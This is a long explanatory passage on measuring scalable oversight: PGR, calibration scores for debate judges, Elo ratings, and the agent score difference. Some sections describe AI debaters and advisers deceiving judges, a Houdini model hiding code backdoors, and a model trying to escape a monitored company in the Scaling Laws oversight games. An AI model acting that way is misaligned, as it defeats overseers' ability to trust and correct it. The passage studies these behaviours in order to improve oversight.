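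Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across their language tasks, so no single task dominates the result. But the median would stay the same if the method failed badly rather than slightly on a few of the 22 tasks. Dividing the total gain by the total gap, as in the bottom row, avoids extreme ratios but gives the most weight to the tasks with the most room for improvement. No way of averaging is neutral, so it helps to see the results for each task.

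### Noise when the gap is small

Each term in PGR comes from a limited number of test questions and training runs, so each has some random error. Dividing by a small gap magnifies that error.

Call the gap G and the true ratio P. If the student's measured score is one point too high, PGR rises by 1/G. If the ceiling is one point too high, PGR falls by about P/G, and if the weak score is one point too high, it falls by about (1 − P)/G. When the three errors are independent and each has standard error s, they combine as follows:

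standard error of PGR ≈ (s / G) × √(1 + P² + (1 − P)²)

For a PGR of 0.5, the square root is √1.5, or about 1.22. Let each score have a standard error of 1 point:

- With a gap of 4 points, the standard error of PGR is 1.22/4, or about 0.31. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes both complete failure and complete success.
- With a gap of 20 points, it is 1.22/20, or about 0.06, and the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62.

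A standard error of 1 point is already quite precise, and takes about 1,900 test questions for a model that is right 75% of the time. The approximation also understates the error when the gap is small, because it treats the denominator as nearly fixed. With these errors, a measured gap of 4 points could easily be a true gap of 2 or 6. However, researchers usually test all three models on the same questions, so if a batch of questions happens to be hard for all of them, much of that error cancels out.

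In Jeon and colleagues' image experiment, PGR varied most across runs where the gap was smallest. On clear photographs, the gap was 7.7 points and the standard deviation of PGR across five runs was 5.7 percentage points. On corrupted photographs, the gaps were all larger than 12 points and the standard deviation never exceeded 2.4 percentage points.

The tests on medical exam questions are a more extreme case. RAVEN's PGR there was 42.6%, the best of any method for that pair of models. The supervisor was right 25.7% of the time, the student 26.5% and the ceiling model 27.6%. The student gained 0.8 points over the supervisor, and all three models did about as well as random guessing among four options.

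Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks and models with a wide gap. Wen and colleagues, whose automated researchers raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, picked their two models partly because the difference between them was substantial. An even simpler step is to report the accuracies next to the ratio, so that readers aren't misled by a headline figure. For example, Jeon and colleagues say that RAVEN improved PGR on image classification by 55% over the best alternative of its kind, which is a rise in average PGR from 10.4% to 16.1%. They report that accuracy improved by 3.7% in relative terms, or about two percentage points.

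### Other ceilings, and a measure without one

Some researchers avoid measuring a ceiling by assuming that it is a perfect score. *Teacher-Free Self-Training* does this with a measure it calls headroom closed:

headroom closed = gain / (1 − starting score)

If a perfect score is used in place of expert performance, the share of the gap closed is the fraction of errors removed. Going from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap, and so does going from 90% to 95%. This measure doesn't require recruiting experts or training another model, and it can't exceed 1. It understates progress when a perfect score is out of reach, for instance because some of the reference answers are wrong.

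*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) uses the same ratio, which it calls "safety headroom closed". AI agents looked for training methods to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattering the user, in small models. Benchmarks supplied the scores, so this was not a test of weak supervision. On each benchmark, 0 means the trained model is no better than the original and 1 means it behaves perfectly.

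Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each behaviour with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom gets about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks gets zero overall. An ordinary average would let a large success on one benchmark hide a failure on another. They also used only benchmarks on which the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. The upper limit keeps the headroom, which is the denominator, from becoming tiny, and the lower limit excludes tasks that the model may be unable to do.

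According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. These figures are not comparable with a PGR, whose ceiling is what a particular model can achieve rather than a perfect score. In the study's last experiment, an AI agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. With the released version as the ceiling, the agent's share would be 65/72, or 90%. A reader given only the 90% figure could not tell that a good deal of misbehaviour remained after either kind of training.

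The figures for the ten behaviours are also biased upward. Each is the best score among roughly 150 methods, as Chen and colleagues point out. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

All of these ratios need the ground truth, so none of them would be available to someone overseeing a real superhuman model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a quantity that would be. They call it misfit, and it measures how far the student's predictions still are from the weak labels after training on them. They prove that, under certain conditions:

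student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

In other words, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof treats squared errors as squared distances. Training moves the student to the point nearest the weak labels among all the predictions it can make. If the truth is also among those predictions, and so is any blend of two of them, then the lines from the student to the truth and to the weak labels meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

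Misfit can be measured without a ceiling or true answers, and in Charikar and colleagues' experiments it closely matched the actual gain. But the theorem covers only numerical predictions scored by squared error, and it assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly, or almost exactly in a weaker version. Outside those conditions, disagreement can mean that the student has added mistakes. Jeon and colleagues' students disagreed with AlexNet on some of the corrupted photographs, which made them less accurate, and without the true labels nobody could have distinguished this from an improvement.

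## Confidence and calibration of judges

When nobody has the true answers, a judge's own confidence is one of the few ways to tell which verdicts to trust. If the judge is right more often when it is more confident, developers can train on the verdicts it is sure of and send the others to a better judge. Otherwise they have to accept or reject all the verdicts together.

Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities because they expect some questions to lead to arguments too complex for any judge to follow. A judge who ends such a debate confident and wrong does much more harm than one who ends it at 50–50, especially if an AI can learn which arguments produce that confidence. On this view, a protocol that improves judges' probabilities is progress even if the share of correct verdicts stays the same.

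### Scoring a probability

Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of p. The log score, in bits, is:

log score = log₂(p)

A judge who assigns 100% probability to the right answer scores 0, the best possible score. A judge who assigns it 80% scores −0.32, one who assigns it 50% scores −1, and one who assigns it 1% scores −6.64.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and certainty in the right answer, so lower is better:

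Brier score = (1 − p)²

Giving the right answer 80% scores 0.04, giving it 50% scores 0.25, and giving it 20% scores 0.64.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that judges get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If experimenters simply awarded p points, a judge who is right 80% of the time would average 0.68 points by stating 80% and 0.80 by stating 100%, so it would pay to exaggerate. With the Brier score, a judge who is right with frequency q and always states p averages:

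q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second is the penalty for misstating that accuracy, and is zero only when p equals q. The log score includes a similar penalty.

| | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, states 80% | −0.72 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, states 99% | −1.34 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Flips a coin, states 50% | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

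The overconfident judge in the second row does worse than a coin flip on the log score but better on the Brier score. The log score gives each of its mistakes a penalty of 6.64 bits, while the Brier penalty for a single mistake is never more than 1. The log score is probably the better guide if one confident mistake could let through a dangerous action. The Brier score may be more suitable when developers average thousands of verdicts and can tolerate a few bad ones.

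### Calibration error and selective accuracy

A proper score depends on both how much judges know and how accurately they report their uncertainty. The last column of the table covers only the second, using expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate ECE, researchers sort verdicts into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of verdicts in its bin.

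A hypothetical judge gives 100 verdicts. The judge is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 54 right (90%), and is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). Confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05, even though the judge is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

Selective accuracy is a judge's accuracy on the verdicts at or above some level of confidence. Researchers report it with coverage, the share of verdicts kept. The invented judge is right 80% of the time overall, but 90% of the time at 60% coverage. Selective accuracy depends only on the order of the confidences. If the judge had stated 70% and 55% instead of 95% and 60%, the ECE would rise to 0.16, but dropping the less confident verdicts would still leave the same 60 verdicts, with the same 90% accuracy.

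Expected calibration error (ECE) alone can make a judge who has learned nothing look good. A judge who answers by coin flip and always states 50% confidence has an ECE of 0, while one who is right 80% of the time but always states 90% has an ECE of 0.10. The second judge is far more useful and has the better log score (−0.79 against −1, using base 2).

Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the probabilities judges gave in every round, instead of only the final ones. Judges of debates between copies of GPT-4 then had the lowest ECE of all four conditions. The researchers attribute this to the many probabilities between 50% and 60%, which judges gave while they were still undecided.

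### Right most of the time, but no better than a coin flip

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the log score, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Without a penalty, a judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would remove the gap in knowledge the experiment was meant to study. The penalty gives judges no reason to misstate their beliefs, because the number of past rounds is already fixed when they state a probability. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the penalty if it is likely to raise their confidence to 92%. For a judge at 50%, confidence would have to rise to about 63%.

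The first three columns below are their results. The last two are calculated from their averages, using a penalty of 0.05 times the average number of rounds.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Average score | Without the penalty | If judges had always stated their average accuracy, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.75 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
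| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

Accuracy is far above chance in all four conditions, but in three of them the average score is worse than the −1 a judge would get by declaring 50–50 at the start and stopping.

The penalty partly explains these low scores. It lowered them by 0.14 to 0.21 bits on average, and without it the three weaker conditions are all close to −1, the score for always answering 50%. But judges who are right 74% to 80% of the time should score much higher than that. If the judges of GPT-4's debates had stated 78% every time, they would have averaged −0.76 before the penalty, but they averaged −1.01. Poorly chosen probabilities therefore lowered their average by at least 0.25 bits, more than the penalty's 0.19. In human debate, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.12 bits.

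Much of that loss probably comes from overconfidence near certainty, where the log score penalizes errors most. In all four conditions, judges who stated 90% to 100% confidence were right less often than that. Even in human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Stating 99% on such verdicts gives an average log score of −0.81, compared with −0.53 for stating 88%. At lower confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

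Human debate did best on every one of these measures, which strengthens the case for debate over consultancy when the debaters are skilled people. The scores are also evidence against using judges' confidence as a filter. Keeping only the verdicts with at least 95% confidence raised accuracy in human debate only from 84% to 88%.

The ECE figures are less precise than the scores. Each condition had between 76 and 154 sessions, and with so few verdicts even a perfectly calibrated judge will show some gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If the verdicts were spread evenly over five bins, that judge's ECE would average about 0.08 with 76 verdicts and 0.06 with 154. The larger number of human debates may therefore account for a little of their advantage in ECE.

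### Dropping the uncertain verdicts

In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges gave probabilities between 5% and 95%. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were lower in debate than in consultancy, whether or not they could question the AI. Dropping debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold the researchers tried.

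The same figures imply that about 77% of the dropped verdicts were correct, even though the judges had less than 75% confidence in each. The judges were underconfident, so a developer who took their probabilities literally would discard many correct verdicts. Dropping verdicts also leaves a model in training without feedback on the third of questions that judges found hardest, which may be the ones where oversight matters most.

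Both studies used stories from QuALITY, but judges were overconfident in Michael and colleagues' study and underconfident in Khan and colleagues'. One likely reason is the confidence scale. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence mostly between 90% and 100%, and Khan and colleagues didn't allow any answer above 95%. Khan and colleagues had also trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Capping confidence is an easy way to prevent the most serious mistakes, but it also prevents judges from reporting that a question is settled.

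Confidence is useful for combining verdicts as well as for dropping them. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts, the most accurate methods gave more weight to confident judges. Carro and colleagues found something similar in 2026 on unfamiliar scientific topics. Weighted voting was their most accurate method for groups of people, and accuracy under it rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. They also found that very confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than others, and that judges who started with less confidence gained more from the debate. None of their methods for combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of groups of language models.

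### Debate on controversial claims

Judges in the QuALITY experiments started with no opinion about the story, whereas those in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study already held strong beliefs. The researchers started with an existing set of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o and then the researchers removed claims that were vague, out of date or easy to guess from the wording, leaving 121. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

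The 68 participants came from a survey of 650 people in the United States. The sceptical half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Participants gave a verdict before and after the session, and each time rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Sessions had three rounds of argument, and participants could ask questions. The AIs could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and participants had to rely on the arguments without reading the sources.

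| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. The paper's summary gives 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but this is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of it arises because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics, the same comparison favours debate by 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). There is also no good evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy differs between the two groups (p = 0.13).

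The change in confidence was more striking:

| | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Consultancy lowered judges' accuracy by only 1.4 points overall, but made their Brier score much worse. The fall in accuracy accounts for almost none of that change. A judge who was right 61.4% of the time and always stated 61.4% confidence would score 0.237, and one who was right 60.0% of the time and always stated 60.0% would score 0.240. Most of the change must come from confidence that no longer matched accuracy. A judge who is right 60% of the time would get the consultancy score of 0.335 by always claiming to be about 91% sure. A judge who is right 70% of the time would get the debate score of 0.231 by always claiming to be about 85% sure, which is still overconfident.

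Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session also became more confident, by an average of 20.0 points with a consultant and 9.9 with debaters. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. A consultant can therefore leave average accuracy almost unchanged while making mistakes harder to catch.

The exact size of debate's advantage is uncertain because the debate judges were more practised and perhaps more careful. Participants did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started with similar accuracy and a similar Brier score, so they weren't noticeably better at judging the claims unaided, but they may have been better at using the arguments.

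The other problem is the confidence scale. The researchers compared each rating directly with how often judges were right. Someone with no idea whether a claim is true has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but might give a confidence of 0. If that counts as a 0% chance of being right, a correct guess gets the worst possible Brier score. This could partly explain why both groups started above 0.25, the score for always stating 50%. A scale from 50% to 100% would have avoided the ambiguity.

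Rahman and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the judge. After debate, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when they gave it their participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs to imitate and showed the debaters the same information. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether such a judge would be less confident when it was wrong.

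### Confidence in model judges

Researchers can ask a language model to state its confidence, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. Khan and colleagues used the second method with GPT-4-Turbo and found that it was consistently overconfident, though people had been underconfident on the same transcripts. It sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and in about a quarter of those cases it was still more than 98% confident. Dropping less confident verdicts also improved accuracy less for the model than for people, especially in consultancy, where accuracy remained low even among its most confident verdicts.

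Newer models have also been overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on JudgeBench, a benchmark for model judges. It used five measures of confidence, including ECE, the Brier score and a version of the log score. Using several measures helps because a model could do well on ECE by being cautious about everything. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so the finding is better evidence that accurate judges can be overconfident than it is of how overconfident today's best judges are.

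*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also describes model judges as overconfident, and studies linear probes on a judge's internal activations as another source of confidence estimates. The aim is to have a cheap model judge the easy cases and send uncertain ones to a more expensive model or a person. That saves money only if most of the cases the cheap model would get wrong are among those it sends on.

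A simpler remedy is to correct the stated confidences afterwards. If a judge is right 85% of the time when it states 95% confidence, developers can replace 95% with 85%. A correction that preserves the order of the confidences can reduce ECE and improve the proper scores, but it doesn't change selective accuracy or help the judge distinguish good verdicts from bad ones.

Developers also need true answers to fit the correction, which they won't have in a real oversight problem. They would have to fit it on questions that people can check and then apply it to questions that people can't. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies a version of this problem by fitting a correction to a model judge on one task and testing it on another. It reports the ranking of verdicts, proper scores, calibration and the risk in later decisions separately, because improving one doesn't guarantee improving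 the others.

### Confidence learned from weak labels

Calibration also matters in weak-to-strong training, because a student could have a high PGR and still be a bad judge of its own reliability.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far the student's calibration can differ from its teacher's. For questions with two possible answers, it amounts to:

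difference in ECE ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

Here d is the average disagreement between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. A student that copies its teacher exactly therefore has the same calibration. But the limit loosens quickly as d grows. A disagreement of 0.01 allows the ECEs to differ by 0.10, and a disagreement of 0.1 allows a difference of 0.31. In practice, the theorem is a reason to avoid poorly calibrated teachers, but it is little use for predicting how well calibrated a particular student will be.

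In one set of experiments, accuracy and calibration conflicted. Small student models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families learned from a teacher model to predict which of two chatbot replies was the preferred, harmless one. Larger students tended to have higher expected calibration error (ECE). As the teacher became more capable, the student became more accurate, but the student's ECE fell and then rose.

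The conflict was clearest when the researchers trained students for longer on labels from the smallest model in each family. Accuracy and ECE both fell towards the teacher's, so the students became less accurate but better calibrated. The largest GPT-2 model eventually did worse than the smallest, which had reached 90.95% accuracy when trained on true labels. A developer who used ECE to decide when to stop training would therefore get a less accurate model than one who used accuracy or PGR and stopped early.

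Labels that are both wrong and confident may be the most harmful to the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such labels can completely destabilise a student's training when the data differ from what the teacher knows. It proposes using a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels are likely to be correct. This resembles dropping a human judge's uncertain verdicts, except that the selection doesn't rely on the teacher's stated confidence.

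## How honest and dishonest sides fare: win rates, Elo ratings and score differences

Some researchers score a protocol by how much better an AI does with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. They use this difference because, if the judge would reward both equally, training a model on the judge's verdicts would not favor honest arguments. This is true even if the judge is usually right because the model happens to be honest already.

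Assigned consultancy already contains this comparison. An adviser wins when the judge picks the answer it argued for, so an honest adviser's win rate is the judge's accuracy, and a dishonest adviser's win rate is the judge's error rate. Rewriting three earlier results this way gives:

| | Honest adviser wins | Dishonest adviser wins | Difference | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 88% | 40% | 48 points | 74% |
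| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 21 points | 60% |

In the last row, arguing for the truth scored 21 points higher, but GPT-4o's arguments did not create that difference. The judges' verdicts already favoured the truth by 23 points on the same measure before anyone had argued.

The last two columns carry the same information. When half of the advisers are honest:

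accuracy = ½ + ½ × (honest win rate − dishonest win rate)

If verdicts are simply right or wrong, the difference between the honest and dishonest win rates ranks protocols exactly as accuracy does. The separate win rates are more useful for predicting how accuracy will change as AIs become more persuasive, because accuracy will rise only if honest advisers gain more than dishonest ones.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

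Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run each question twice, with the debaters swapping answers, and average the results. A debater that wins 70% of the time with one set of answers and 40% with the other has a win rate of 55%, so it is slightly more persuasive than its opponent. Calculating the win rate doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can check.

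A win rate also depends on the opponent. To compare many debaters at once, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, which gives each player a number such that:

A's expected win rate against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives an expected win rate of 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Researchers choose the ratings that best fit the observed win rates. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of one debater, the basic version of Claude 2.1, to zero.

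To find out whether arguing for the truth helps, researchers use the ground truth to rate each debater as two players, one who always argues for the correct answer and one who always argues for the incorrect answer. The correct-side advantage is the first player's rating minus the second's. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the Elo formula converts this advantage into a predicted judge accuracy, which is 76% for an advantage of 200 points. Conversely, the 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges corresponds to an advantage of about 350 points.

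### Stronger debaters and stronger advisers

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models. Some debaters wrote several drafts and submitted the most persuasive one, and others revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater played four matches against opponents with similar records, over 291 questions about QuALITY stories. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

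Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the trend was similar with two weaker judges.

This is the most encouraging result for debate as a training method, because developers can raise a debater's overall rating without knowing any true answers, and in this tournament the more persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. The two findings are not fully independent, since a larger correct-side advantage implies higher accuracy by arithmetic. The second experiment shows that the pattern also holds on new questions.

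With a single adviser, the trend reversed. As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, the adviser's win rate rose more when it was wrong than when it was right, and the judge became less accurate. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues say this kind of session could induce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

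The difference also has an arithmetical explanation. When two copies debate, one side's win is the other side's loss, so their win rates add up to 100%. In consultancy, an honest and a dishonest adviser can both approach 100%, and a judge who believes both of them is right half of the time. Khan and colleagues added this end point, a 100% win rate with 50% accuracy, to their data before drawing some of their trend lines for consultancy. The point is correct, but those lines are not based on observations alone.

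In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trends across several kinds of task. They rated five debaters on 512 pairings, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. All five did better when they argued for the correct answer. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with a debater's rating, and the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, the advantage showed no clear trend, and neither ratings nor accuracy differed much between debaters. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy.

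Those debates had only opening statements, so neither side could respond to the other. This makes them a weak test of the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell, and longer debates might have shown a stronger trend. The two studies' ratings are on different scales, because Kenton and colleagues divide by 500 in the Elo formula instead of 400. A 200-point lead therefore means a 72% win rate in their study and 76% in Khan and colleagues'.

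### What else raises a rating

A high Elo rating shows that a debater persuades a particular judge, for whatever reason. One reason is the length of its arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer ones higher, so the researchers enforced word limits in their main experiments.

Ratings from one judge may not apply to another. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with human judges. Model judges had given the first, based on Claude 2.1, a rating of 79 and the second, based on GPT-3.5, a rating of −60. With those ratings, the first should beat the second 69% of the time, but the two had very similar results with human judges. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family.

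Another weakness of the correct-side advantage is that it is large when a model lies badly. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend an incorrect answer. If a debater always did so, the judge would be right every time and the advantage would be enormous, but the debates would not have tested how the judge copes with a capable liar. They therefore recommend improving debaters by their overall rating rather than by the judge's accuracy. A debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the incorrect answer loses half of its debates, which lowers its overall rating.

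### Rating the overseer as well

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each language model plays both roles and receives a separate Elo rating for each. The researchers then compare these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers.

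The study used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret enemy. In Debate, the Guard judges two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

| | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
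|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis improve quickly, Guards hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

The middle column shows why separate ratings are useful. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not get better at misleading them, as a protocol's designers would want. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern.

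The percentages are harder to interpret. The 400-point gap is in general ability, and the models that Engels and colleagues tested ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points. No Guard ever faced a Houdini 400 points above it, so the percentages come from extending the fitted lines. They also describe a chain of overseers rather than a single contest. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next.

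As a simplified example, suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that the game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally able. If Houdini is 400 points more able than the Guard, their ratings in the game are equal and the Guard wins 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two contests, and the Guard leads each by 200 points and wins it 76% of the time. Both must succeed, so oversight works 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. With three steps, the success rate falls to 56%, because the extra risk of failure outweighs the larger lead at each step. Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps that gives the highest success rate for each game.

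This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a mistake in an early step could make later ones more likely to fail, for example if a dishonest model became trusted and then oversaw its successor.

Debate's 51.7% win rate is close to the 50% that a judge would achieve by picking a side at random. In the other games, as Engels and colleagues point out, random players almost never win. Debate's much higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is the most effective of the four forms of oversight.

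The ratings can also mix several skills. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini loses if it fails to write a working backdoor in five attempts. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but the Guard was no less likely to find the ones that worked. The steep improvement among Houdinis therefore came from better programming, not better deception. The conditions for winning don't penalise a Guard that flags every program, though such a Guard would be useless in practice.

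### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a score for how much a protocol rewards honesty, which applies to any protocol, with or without an opponent. They argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, and illustrate this with an invented protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate. OpenTrust could therefore be more accurate than any real protocol with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight and the judge would still believe the AI if it began to lie.

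Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares two sessions on the same question. In one, the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives that answer a probability of p(T). In the other, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability of p(F). In its logarithmic form:

ASD = ln p(T) − ln p(F)

In OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the AI gains nothing from being honest. The ASD stays 0 however often the AI tells the truth. This is an advantage over accuracy in open consultancy, which depends on how current models behave, and that behavior could change.

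The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different sessions. A trusting judge might assign the true answer a probability of 80% after hearing an honest adviser, and the false answer 60% after hearing a dishonest one. The ASD is then ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = 0.29.

When two copies of the same model debate simultaneously, one argues for each answer, so the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as "the AI". If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 80%, the false answer gets 20%, and the ASD is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The ASD therefore depends only on the probability the judge gives the true answer, which makes it equivalent to a score for the judge. In consultancy, a single session isn't enough to calculate the ASD, because it shows how the judge responds to an honest adviser or to a dishonest one, but not both.

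### Two versions of the formula

The logarithmic form can give a high score to a judge who has learned almost nothing. A judge who distrusts everyone might assign 2% probability to the true answer after an honest session and 1% to the false answer after a dishonest one. These probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but the ASD is ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69, more than twice the trusting judge's 0.29.

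For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a second form based on the Brier score, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. They define it as:

ASD = −[(p(T) − 1)² + p(F)²] + [p(T)² + (p(F) − 1)²]

The squares cancel when the brackets are multiplied out, which leaves a much simpler formula:

ASD = 2 × (p(T) − p(F))

This version runs from −2 to 2 and is closely related to a familiar quantity. When the AI argues for the false answer, the judge gives the truth the remaining probability, 1 − p(F). If the AI argues for each answer half of the time, the average probability that the judge gives to the truth is:

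½ × p(T) + ½ × (1 − p(F)) = ½ + ASD/4

The Brier form of the ASD therefore ranks protocols exactly as this average does.

| | p(T) | p(F) | ASD, log form | ASD, Brier form | Average probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Judge who distrusts everyone | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| OpenTrust | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

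This weakens part of the case against earlier experiments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that judge accuracy and ASD are not equivalent for consultancy. They are right about the logarithmic form, and about accuracy when the adviser chooses its own answer. But when researchers assign the adviser each answer half the time, accuracy measures almost the same thing as the Brier form, with verdicts in place of probabilities. OpenTrust would score 50% in those experiments too.

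The published Brier formula is slightly unusual because it combines probabilities from two separate sessions. Calculating a Brier score for each session and then subtracting would give 2 × (p(T) − p(F)) × (2 − p(T) − p(F)). The two methods give the same result when the probabilities add up to 1, as they do in simultaneous debate, but for the trusting judge in the table, the second method would give 0.24 instead of 0.40.

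A score meant to predict the effects of training should use the same reward as the training. If a model's reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, raising that probability from 1% to 2% increases the reward more than raising it from 60% to 80%, and the logarithmic form measures the model's incentive correctly. If the reward is the probability itself, the model's incentive to be honest is p(T) − p(F), which is half of the Brier form.

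### A test on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Each problem came with a correct solution and a plausible wrong one written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and from DeepSeek-V3 without one.

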